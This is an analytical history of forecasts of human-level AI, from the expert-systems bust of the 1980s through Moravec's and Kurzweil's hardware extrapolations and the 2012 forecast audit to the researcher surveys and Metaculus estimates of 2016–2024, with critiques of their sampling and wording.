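Schank told the panel about a forecast of his own that had failed. About ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He now admitted that he had not done it and might not manage it in fifty. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University recalled that only five years earlier AI people "used to go around talking about" cloning the human mind, which had scared him.

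Other speakers thought the danger was overstated. John McDermott said that people who might pay for a system usually asked for less than he would have proposed, and he doubted that they would withdraw support if disappointed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among the companies but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. An audience member objected that companies were training staff with a book and a one-day tutorial, and did have high expectations. Another, from a large corporation, said his group was already trying to drop the term "AI".

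The panel mostly discussed whether products would disappoint customers and funders. Schank feared that the commercial work itself was drawing people away from the original problem. He said researchers' expectations were too low, because they had forgotten that they were supposed to be doing science and were "nowhere near the solution".

### Were there forecasts of human-level AI?

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow, profitable products rather than human-level AI. His main evidence is a collection of 65 published forecasts, which includes only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power to the level of the human brain, so they owed little to expert systems. The historian Daniel Crevier similarly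 recalled that broad AI seemed as if it might still be many years off, but systems that captured one kind of expertise suddenly seemed close.

Some of the rhetoric was broader. The 1982 *Fortune* article opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asked whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. Muehlhauser reasonably dismisses this as a hook, since the rest of the article is about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. It's harder to dismiss the Fifth Generation's "intelligent computers", or Cyc, whose goal went well beyond any one profession. But neither plan, as these histories describe them, gave a date for a machine that could do everything a person can. Feigenbaum's argument was about national competitiveness. Galanos similarly finds that prospective investors in AI cared about industrial or military benefits, not artificial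 brains.

The count of three is weaker evidence than it looks. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with advanced AI, assembled the collection, and Muehlhauser warns that people with other social connections might have found quite different forecasts. The three exclude the ranges of several centuries that McCarthy and Minsky gave in these years, perhaps because ranges that wide hardly count as predictions. A search of publications would also miss what researchers said in conversation, such as Schank's ten-year promise or the talk of cloning minds. Muehlhauser knew of no survey of experts between 1972 and 2005 that could show whether the published forecasts matched what the field as a whole believed.

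Some researchers may have kept quiet about dates because they had concluded, as Schank had, that human-level AI was far away. Others may have expected it fairly soon but remembered what had happened to people who said so. Winston's remark and Drew McDermott's call for the field to discipline itself both show that researchers were thinking about their reputation. If half the field had privately expected human-level AI by 2000 but thought it unwise to say so in print, the published record would look much the same. Muehlhauser's reading is therefore a good account of what investors were paying for, but a weaker account of what researchers believed.

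### The collapse

Maintenance was one of the main reasons the business failed. R1 had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980 and 2,500 about four years later. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that it had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that roughly half of them changed every year. That is about 60 changed rules a week. DEC's engineers had needed a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the system themselves. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. It could afford them if it was saving tens of millions of dollars a year. At a firm whose system saved $100,000, one specialist's pay could have used up much of the benefit, especially because a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

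Expert systems were also unreliable at the edge of their knowledge and could not learn. Even when they worked, they often dealt with only a small part of a professional's job. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's time. Firms that sold shells (expert systems without the knowledge) found that customers wanted the knowledge included, because collecting it was the main expense.

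Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and others sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the language of most AI research. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo, which had many more customers, overtook these machines and cost far less. None of the four best-known companies that specialised in expert systems exists today, although two lasted until they were acquired in 1998 and 1999.

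At the end of 1987, about three years after Ohlander forecast steady government support, DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle and moved its computing money towards high-performance numerical machines. Disappointing results were part of the reason, but the Reagan administration was also cutting budgets, and the agency's work on speech recognition had gone well.

The boom ended at different times in different places. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. But DEC had 40 expert systems in use in 1988, with more on the way, and Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii's *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988) still reported cost savings at firms such as IBM and Toyota. In South Korea, AI funding and publications kept rising into the early 1990s. Some of the technology survived under other names, such as "business logic", which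 programmers in the 1990s used for much the same rule-based software.

Funding and attention fell severely after customers were disappointed by software that cost too much to maintain. Almost nobody had published a date for human-level AI, so the fall did not follow a missed forecast. People outside the laboratories were forecasting human-level AI before the money returned. Conference attendance kept falling until about 1999, and Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that nobody talked about replicating the full range of human intelligence any more. But a close-knit group of futurists emerged in the 1990s, and its members made 18 of the 65 forecasts in the collection that Muehlhauser studied.

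## Singularity forecasts from the 1980s to 2012, and the first audits of them

The founders Simon and Minsky had based their forecasts of human-level AI on what early programs could do, but later forecasters relied mainly on the falling price of computing. These included Moravec, the inventor and entrepreneur Ray Kurzweil, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Their method gave readers numbers to check, and by 2012 researchers had collected enough forecasts to examine them as a group.

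### From the retina to the brain

The hardware argument began as a reason for pessimism. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s his laboratory's computer was far too slow even for basic real-time stereo vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec estimated that the brain performs about a trillion operations per second, a million times as many as the computers AI researchers were using.

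His later estimates started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and programmers had written software that did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina looks for edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
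3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10⁵ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.
4. Nobody would tie up a supercomputer to do what a person can do, so the date that matters is when a machine this powerful costs about $1,000.

Moravec put that date in the 2020s, which can be roughly checked against his own figures. In 1998 a supercomputer costing about $20 million could do a few million MIPS. If "a few" means three, $1,000 bought about 150 MIPS. Computing power per dollar then had to grow about 670,000-fold, or a little over 19 doublings. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The $1,000 brain would arrive in about 2017 at the fastest of these rates, 2027 at the middle rate and 2037 at the slowest.

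He cross-checked his estimate of the brain's computing power in two ways. Deep Blue played chess with the power of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about one thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply one thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nothing independent supports that fraction, so the agreement adds little support for the estimate. His estimate of the brain's memory, 100 million megabytes, also matched the usual ratio of one megabyte per MIPS, but only because he assumed that each synapse stores one byte.

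An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. In the mid-1980s Moravec had scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got a figure ten times lower. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or five years at the 18-month rate. Much larger errors were possible, though. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a 1992 workshop at which one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. At the 18-month rate, those views are about 35 years apart.

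Hardware trends can be used to date human-level AI only if software keeps up, and Moravec argued that it did. He pointed to thirty years of work on computer vision, in which programs running at 1 MIPS could follow a white line, those at 10 MIPS could track complex grey patches, and those at 100 MIPS could follow a road. Programs that read text or recognised speech had improved in the same way. This is fair evidence about perception, where researchers had methods that worked better on faster machines, but weaker evidence about abilities for which they had no working method.

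Armstrong and Sotala (2012) make a similar objection in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They distinguish "grind", in which enough work and money produce a result on a fairly predictable schedule, from insight, which nobody can schedule. For example, mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture, because a proof would need new insight. A forecaster who predicts AI by extrapolating hardware progress must therefore show that AI requires no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many did not.

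Moravec's dates moved a good deal before they settled. The table follows his own recollections.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second for the brain | Machine and conditions | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, with an effort like the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | Not stated | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
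| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The early delays in Moravec's forecasts had more to do with money than with technology. When no Apollo-scale project appeared, he assumed a smaller effort, and then gave up on a special effort and waited for ordinary computers to become cheap enough. From the mid-1980s his date hardly changed, because his estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold but computer prices also began to fall faster.

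### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's fixed date

In his paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He based this largely on the trend in hardware, for which he cited Moravec, so the two men's forecasts were not independent. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave definite dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

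He meant something broader than human-level AI, since superhuman intelligence might also come from large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, or biology. He expected many false starts in developing the software. If so, he thought, self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

Seventeen years later, Vinge (2010) kept the same window in *The Technological Singularity*. This was consistent, since five years without a singularity might push back his median date but not the end of the window.

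Kurzweil explains in Edge's *The Singularity* that most inventions fail because of bad timing, so he began modeling technology trends to time his own. He grouped the trends under a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, speeds up over time. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he said that computer speed per unit of cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year when he wrote.

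Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about 2023 and one cent to buy it in about 2037. That fall in price requires computing per dollar to double every ten months. Because he expected faster progress than Moravec did, he arrived at the same decade despite his higher estimate.

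Kurzweil expected machines to match people a few years after the hardware became cheap. Armstrong and Sotala quote him as saying that one of his "key (and consistent) predictions" was that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critic's account, he has repeatedly claimed that an AI will be able to do everything any human can by 2029, and that the singularity will follow by 2045. His intermediate dates were less consistent. A list of his milestones in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, gives 2020 as the year when $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, three years earlier than in his book.

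Kurzweil kept to 2029 while opinion around him moved much closer to that date. Among published predictions made from 2000 to about 2012, the median for AI researchers outside the AGI field was 2051, 22 years after his. By October 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI was only about a year after his. Kurzweil's consistency doesn't show by itself how well he was reasoning. A forecaster who never changes a date may be ignoring the evidence, or may be extrapolating a trend that has continued and so have no reason to change it.

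Armstrong and colleagues asked whether Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Meteor impacts could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and the ancient Greeks might have begun a small industrial revolution, so a law that fixes the timing of such events is almost certainly wrong. They found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed it. The computing trend alone held up much better, because it had already continued through several changes of technology.

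Armstrong and colleagues also broke Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Investigations that Kurzweil commissioned gave him scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for such specific predictions, but they concluded from the gap between the volunteers' ratings and Kurzweil's scores that he made poor use of feedback, and that his model of computing deserved more trust than his judgement. The assessments tested how well he could foresee the uses of cheaper computers, but not whether a computer as powerful as a brain would be as intelligent as one.

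### The mailing lists

Many forecasters of the 1990s knew one another. Muehlhauser names two mailing lists, Extropy Chat and SL4, where they discussed the singularity and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits. Others did not take part in the lists but regularly spoke or corresponded with several people who did. Moravec published his 1998 paper in the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who posted heavily on Extropy Chat, co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

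These connections reduce the weight of the group's 18 forecasts. Similar dates from 18 strangers working separately would be some evidence that their reasoning was sound, but people who read the same estimates of the brain and discuss them with one another may only be repeating one calculation. However, Muehlhauser does not trace who influenced whom, and some members may have joined the lists because they already expected a singularity soon.

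### The 2012 audit

The Singularity Institute was also behind the first large collection of AI forecasts. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute then analysed the dates.

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Predicting the arrival of AI is a one-off task, and most forecasters get no feedback. Some made up for this by building a model or splitting the problem into parts, but a surprisingly large number relied on their feelings.

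Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using these rules:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source summarised the opinions of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he took that date without correcting it.

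He had to use his judgement on phrases such as "within thirty years", which could describe a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later edition of the collection, gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's rules could place them 50 years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, counting people in related fields such as software development as experts. Experts' predictions commonly differed by 50 years. Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2014 that, excluding predictions beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

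The audit then tested the saying that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. The usual explanation is that forecasters like this distance because it makes their work seem relevant but keeps anyone from proving them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). They called the expert figure weak evidence of a preference for this range. The similarity between the two groups troubled them more, because it suggested that experts and non-experts arrived at their dates through similar psychological processes. They acknowledged that experts might still be more accurate.

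Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, formulated it in 2007, influenced by Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

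That result doesn't rule out a looser version of the law, in which people predict AI within their own lifetimes. A 40-year-old who expected AI in twenty years would fit this version but fail the five-year test. If the looser version were true, older forecasters should tend to predict shorter waits, since they have less time left. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (r = −0.017), which counts against both versions.

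### The mistake about failed predictions

By 2012, the dates given in 15 predictions of human-level AI had passed without it arriving. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how many years ahead each of these dates had been when the prediction was made, and the graph looked much like the one for all predictions. They inferred that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

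AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI, one in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By 2011, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Three of these six failures were ten-year predictions, two were twenty-year and one was thirty-year. Ten-year predictions therefore make up half of the failures but only a third of all nine predictions, even though forecasters made the same mix of predictions each time.

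The predicted waits in failed forecasts should therefore be shorter than those in the whole collection. If they aren't, later forecasters must have given a different mix of waits from earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

AI Impacts then compared older and newer predictions directly, which avoids the problem. Forecasters before and after 2000 predicted AI a similar number of years ahead. The share expecting AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap chance could easily produce. Armstrong and Sotala were therefore partly right about the similarity, even though their argument for it failed.

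All six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If early and late forecasters had been equally optimistic, the chance of this would have been (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. But Michie's 1972 survey was no more optimistic than modern surveys, so the difference may come from who chose to publish.

### Who was in the sample

The original collection also counted the results of some large surveys as single predictions, included duplicates, and contained entries that were not about general AI. AI Impacts removed these, along with repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some that were missing. This left 65 of the original 95. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, but the mean rose from 2040 to 2046.

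Even in the cleaned data, Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s, and people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Kruel interviewed a diverse set of people, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the historian Richard Carrier and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, but he asked them nearly the same questions at nearly the same time. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI created.

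Muehlhauser lists 5 early scientists, 18 futurists, 23 interviewees and 29 others, which add up to 75, not the 65 he reports. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a 2026 copy of the study, has the same numbers. If "29" is a misprint for 19, the total is right and the first three groups make up 71% of it, close to his stated share. A misprint is the most likely explanation, but only his spreadsheet could confirm it.

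The forecasters' specialities also affected the dates. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found these medians:

| Group | Predictions | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this is because people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field. If so, experts would be more optimistic than equally well-informed people who had chosen their careers at random. AI Impacts concedes that AGI researchers might instead know something that others don't. It also did not check whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions in earlier years, which would account for some of the gap. The size of the gap is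 uncertain because one group had only 13 people and the other 16.

Another bias affects which opinions get published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect early dates to appear more often. People who think AI is close have more cause to worry about it in public, and publishers prefer surprising claims. Someone writing a book about 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, but may leave it out if they expect it in 2080.

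Even a careful collector of forecasts can miss one side of a disagreement. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection included Kurzweil's prediction that this would happen but omitted Kapor's prediction that it would not.

To estimate this bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who had less reason to respond only if they had something exciting to say. In three of seven comparisons, the survey's median fell within the range of the statements. Of the other four medians, three were later, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and one was 2 years earlier. AI Impacts concluded that publication bias makes the median date less than a decade too early. This estimate is rough because the groups matched only loosely and Kruel's interviews counted as both statements and surveys.

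### Is AI always twenty years away?

The saying fits about a third of the predictions in the original collection, where 34 of the 95 fell 16 to 25 years ahead. The data also can't support the word "always", because most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another. Kruel's interviews alone supply roughly a third of the edited set.

The saying also fits some individuals badly. The wait Kurzweil predicted shrank from thirty years in 1999 to three in 2026. Moravec's grew from ten years to twenty and then to at least thirty-five, but began to shrink once he settled on a date around 2030. Good is a better example of a forecaster who kept postponing, since he postponed his date by sixteen years over a period of eight years.

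Even a group that did keep saying "twenty years" would not necessarily be wrong to do so. As in the constant-chance example, a forecaster's median date can move later every year without any error on her part. AI Impacts likewise argues that the similarity between old and new predictions is some evidence that forecasters were ignoring events, but weaker evidence than it seems. It also considers the evidence weak that people choose distant dates to protect their reputations.

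The audit's finding of disagreement holds up better. When experts give dates fifty years apart, most of them must be wrong by a wide margin. The audit's claim that experts and non-experts are indistinguishable is less secure. The non-expert category may have combined futurists, who gave early dates, with other outsiders, who gave very late ones, so their average resembled the experts'. The groups do differ in the edited data, but the differences could just as easily come from who joins each group as from what its members know.

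## How forecasts shortened between 2016 and 2024

Most collections of AI predictions contain only what people chose to publish, but surveys sent to every author at a conference also include researchers who would never have published a date. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led surveys of this kind in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was about 2060 in both 2016 and 2022, but 2042 by the end of 2024. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for general AI moved roughly forty years closer between 2020 and 2025.

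### Surveys before 2022

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, including attendees of a conference on AGI and attendees of one on the philosophy of AI. The median estimates were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

The 2016 median of 2061 is later than those figures, probably more because of differences between the surveys than because of a loss of confidence. Müller and Bostrom used a looser definition of HLMI and surveyed an audience whose interest in AGI made early dates more likely. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys since 1972. Most of the medians fell between 2035 and 2050, but those from 2016 onwards mostly fell between 2040 and 2070. Definitions varied across these surveys too, so the later dates are weak evidence that anyone had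 changed their mind.

### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues to take part in ESPAI. The 2024 figures below come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected those results in December 2024 and published them 21 months later. The last two columns give the dates by which respondents in aggregate saw a 50% chance of HLMI and of the automation of all occupations.

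| Survey | Responses | Response rate | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round, which equals 2022 plus the median wait of 37 years, but Grace and colleagues give 2060. For the 2024 round, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* mentions 1,489 respondents, but that is the number who answered the questions about human extinction.

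Between 2016 and 2022, the answers moved in different directions. The date for HLMI moved one year earlier. Under the constant-chance model, six uneventful years would have moved it six years later, so researchers had become slightly more confident on this question. But the date for all occupations moved 28 years later. Respondents also placed 15 of the 18 specific tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 further in the future. By the summer of 2022, GPT-3, the language model that convinced many people that larger models would keep improving, had been public for two years.

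Then both dates moved much closer in fourteen months, HLMI by 13 years and all occupations by 48. Each revision cut the remaining wait by about a third. Measured from October 2023, the wait for HLMI fell from about 36 years to 24, and the wait for all occupations fell from about 140 years to 93. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027, but this shortened the wait from five years to about three.

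The next round shows the same pattern. As of December 2024, the previous year's forecast dates were 22 and 91 years away, and the new ones were 17 and 73 years away, cuts of about 23% and 20%. Respondents would shorten both forecasts by about the same proportion if they decided that AI was progressing faster across the board but didn't change their view of how far it had to go. Four aggregate figures can't prove that they reasoned this way, and the similarity may be partly luck. Still, the 48-year revision need not reflect a larger change of mind than the 13-year one.

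### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions about human-level performance. One group estimated when HLMI would arrive, which covers every *task*, and the other estimated the date of "full automation of labour", which covers every *occupation*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do all tasks should be able to do all occupations, or nearly all. Yet the median date for full automation was later than the median for HLMI by 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024.

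80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people continuing to work in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines could do everything better. That would contradict the instructions, which told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself. The order of the questions may also have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case in mind. The people asked about tasks did not do this, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which of these differences matters.

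There was a further split within each group. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and had to supply the years ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance?"). The others received fixed years and had to supply the probabilities ("What is the chance within 20 years?"). A person with settled beliefs would describe the same distribution either way. But the raw answers for HLMI in 2023, which Adamczewski tabulates, differ greatly:

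| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

Grace and colleagues fitted curves to these answers, and the two versions gave median waits of 17 and 34 years. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year revision between 2022 and 2023, and the gap between tasks and occupations is even larger.

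Wording can't explain the revision, because the surveys used both versions in both years. The drop in the HLMI date was statistically significant among people given fixed probabilities (*p* = 0.0001), as was the drop for all occupations (*p* = 0.0052). Even the longer of the two waits in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. "A third sooner than last year" is therefore a fairly good summary of what the field believed in 2023, but "2047" is a poor one, because a researcher's answer can double or quadruple depending on the wording.

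Adamczewski found that journalists and other writers reported the HLMI result, which gave the earlier date, far more widely than the one for occupations. He combined the two results and took the median across respondents instead of the mean, which gave 2073 for the 2023 survey, though he had very little confidence that the median was the better choice. Readers who saw only the HLMI figures would have been right about the direction of the change, but would have thought the field much more confident than its other answers suggest.

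### Did the respondents change?

Each survey round used a new sample, so the forecast dates could have moved because different people replied, although recruiting more widely in 2023 had no notable effect.

Low response rates are a more common complaint. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who were not worried about AI might have ignored the survey, and that the 15% response rate was low enough to allow a large bias of this kind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and about 95% of those who answered one reached the end. She does find that women were only 66% as likely to respond as the average, and that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely. The latter group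 expected HLMI sooner, so their lower response rate made the median forecast too late.

These arguments mostly concern the survey's findings on risk. A bias would distort the trend in dates only if it had grown between rounds. The response rate fell only slightly between 2022 and 2023, from 17% to 15%, so it is unlikely to have caused a 13-year change. It then fell by a third, to 10%, while the date moved by just five years, so the most recent shift is less secure. According to Portfolio, the researchers also think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey samples from. If people there expect AI sooner, as their leaders do, this bias makes the 2024 median too late.

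Only Zhang and colleagues put the question to the same researchers twice. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 to their earlier answers. The team kept the 2016 definition of HLMI for this group. The aggregate forecast of the 49 for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

The forecast slipped by 14 years in about three and a third years, twice the rate at which I. J. Good's forecasts slipped in the 1960s. With 49 people, though, the difference was not statistically significant. Those who replied were also less likely to have studied in Asia than those who did not, so they were not quite a representative sample of the original group.

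The newly recruited researchers in the same study gave a median of 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues obtained when they reanalysed the 2016 answers by the same method. But Zhang's team had changed the definition of HLMI, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The new recruits were asked when machines would be able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, which is an easier standard. Under the 2016 definition, they would presumably have given a date later than 2060.

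If the 49 experienced researchers really did lose confidence, the medians of the late 2010s may have stayed stable because more optimistic newcomers offset them. The field was growing fast enough for this to happen. Optimistic newcomers could also account for some of the change after 2022, though they would have had to be remarkably optimistic and numerous to move the median by 13 years in fourteen months. No one has published a matched comparison for that period.

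### Metaculus and the superforecasters

Forecasters outside the field began to revise earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, when Metaculus opened its question on general AI in 2020, forecasters expected it in about 50 years. 80,000 Hours calls this figure a median in one place and a mean in another, and a few very late dates can pull a mean far beyond the median. The question was also new, so the first forecasts probably came from a fairly small group.

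Grace and colleagues cite a median of 2039 for 2023 and 2031 for 2025. The 2039 figure comes from a literature review that Epoch AI published in January 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for less than two months and the GPT-4 model had not yet appeared. If the starting point was about 2070, roughly thirty of the forty years' revision had happened by then, so the revision was due more to events between 2020 and 2022, such as GPT-3 and the larger language and image models of spring 2022, than to GPT-4.

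Language models alone could not have met the question's robotics criterion, and 80,000 Hours describes robotics as lagging behind the rest of AI. To bring the date forward by decades, forecasters therefore had to infer from progress in language that robotics would follow, or that AI would soon speed up work on robots.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters about AGI, using the same definition, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 33 who answered gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. ESPAI respondents that summer gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. Linear interpolation between those two points gives about 35% by 2048, even though HLMI is the harder standard to meet. So the superforecasters were less confident than AI researchers, and much less confident than Metaculus users.

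Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, gave the same event about a 28% chance by 2030 in early 2023, with a median of 2043. Their forecast too had moved considerably earlier since the previous year. This is some evidence against the explanation that people with good forecasting records are properly sceptical of dramatic change and everyone else was getting carried away. Samotsvety had spent much more time on AI than the tournament's superforecasters. Studying AI might make good forecasters expect it sooner, or good forecasters who already expect it soon might be the ones who study it, and comparing the two groups cannot settle which.

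The tournament's organisers had superforecasters and specialists exchange arguments for months, partly in mixed teams, to test whether they could persuade each other. The two groups hardly converged on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with final medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. These forecasts concern risk rather than dates, but the result suggests that hearing other people's forecasts, and even their reasons, does not readily change a careful forecaster's mind.

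### Two people who explained themselves

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, completed a forecasting model that estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons with the brain and with evolution. Her median forecast was then about 2050. In August 2022, nearly four months before the release of ChatGPT, she moved it to 2040. She cited events, such as unexpectedly fast progress in a few areas and no sign that larger models had stopped improving, and also changes in her own reasoning. Part of the ten-year shift came from a change in what she was forecasting, because she now had a lower standard in mind, an AI that could automate AI research and so bring about the rest.

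Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind reached a far larger audience. He had done much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI, and he left Google in spring 2023 so he could speak freely about its dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The same week, he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

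Hinton explained his reasoning in *MIT Technology Review* by comparing brains with language models. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person has. He inferred that the models might learn better than the brain does. He also pointed out that identical copies of a model can each learn something different and share it at once, which people cannot do. For decades he had assumed that making artificial networks more like the brain would improve them, but the new models made him doubt it.

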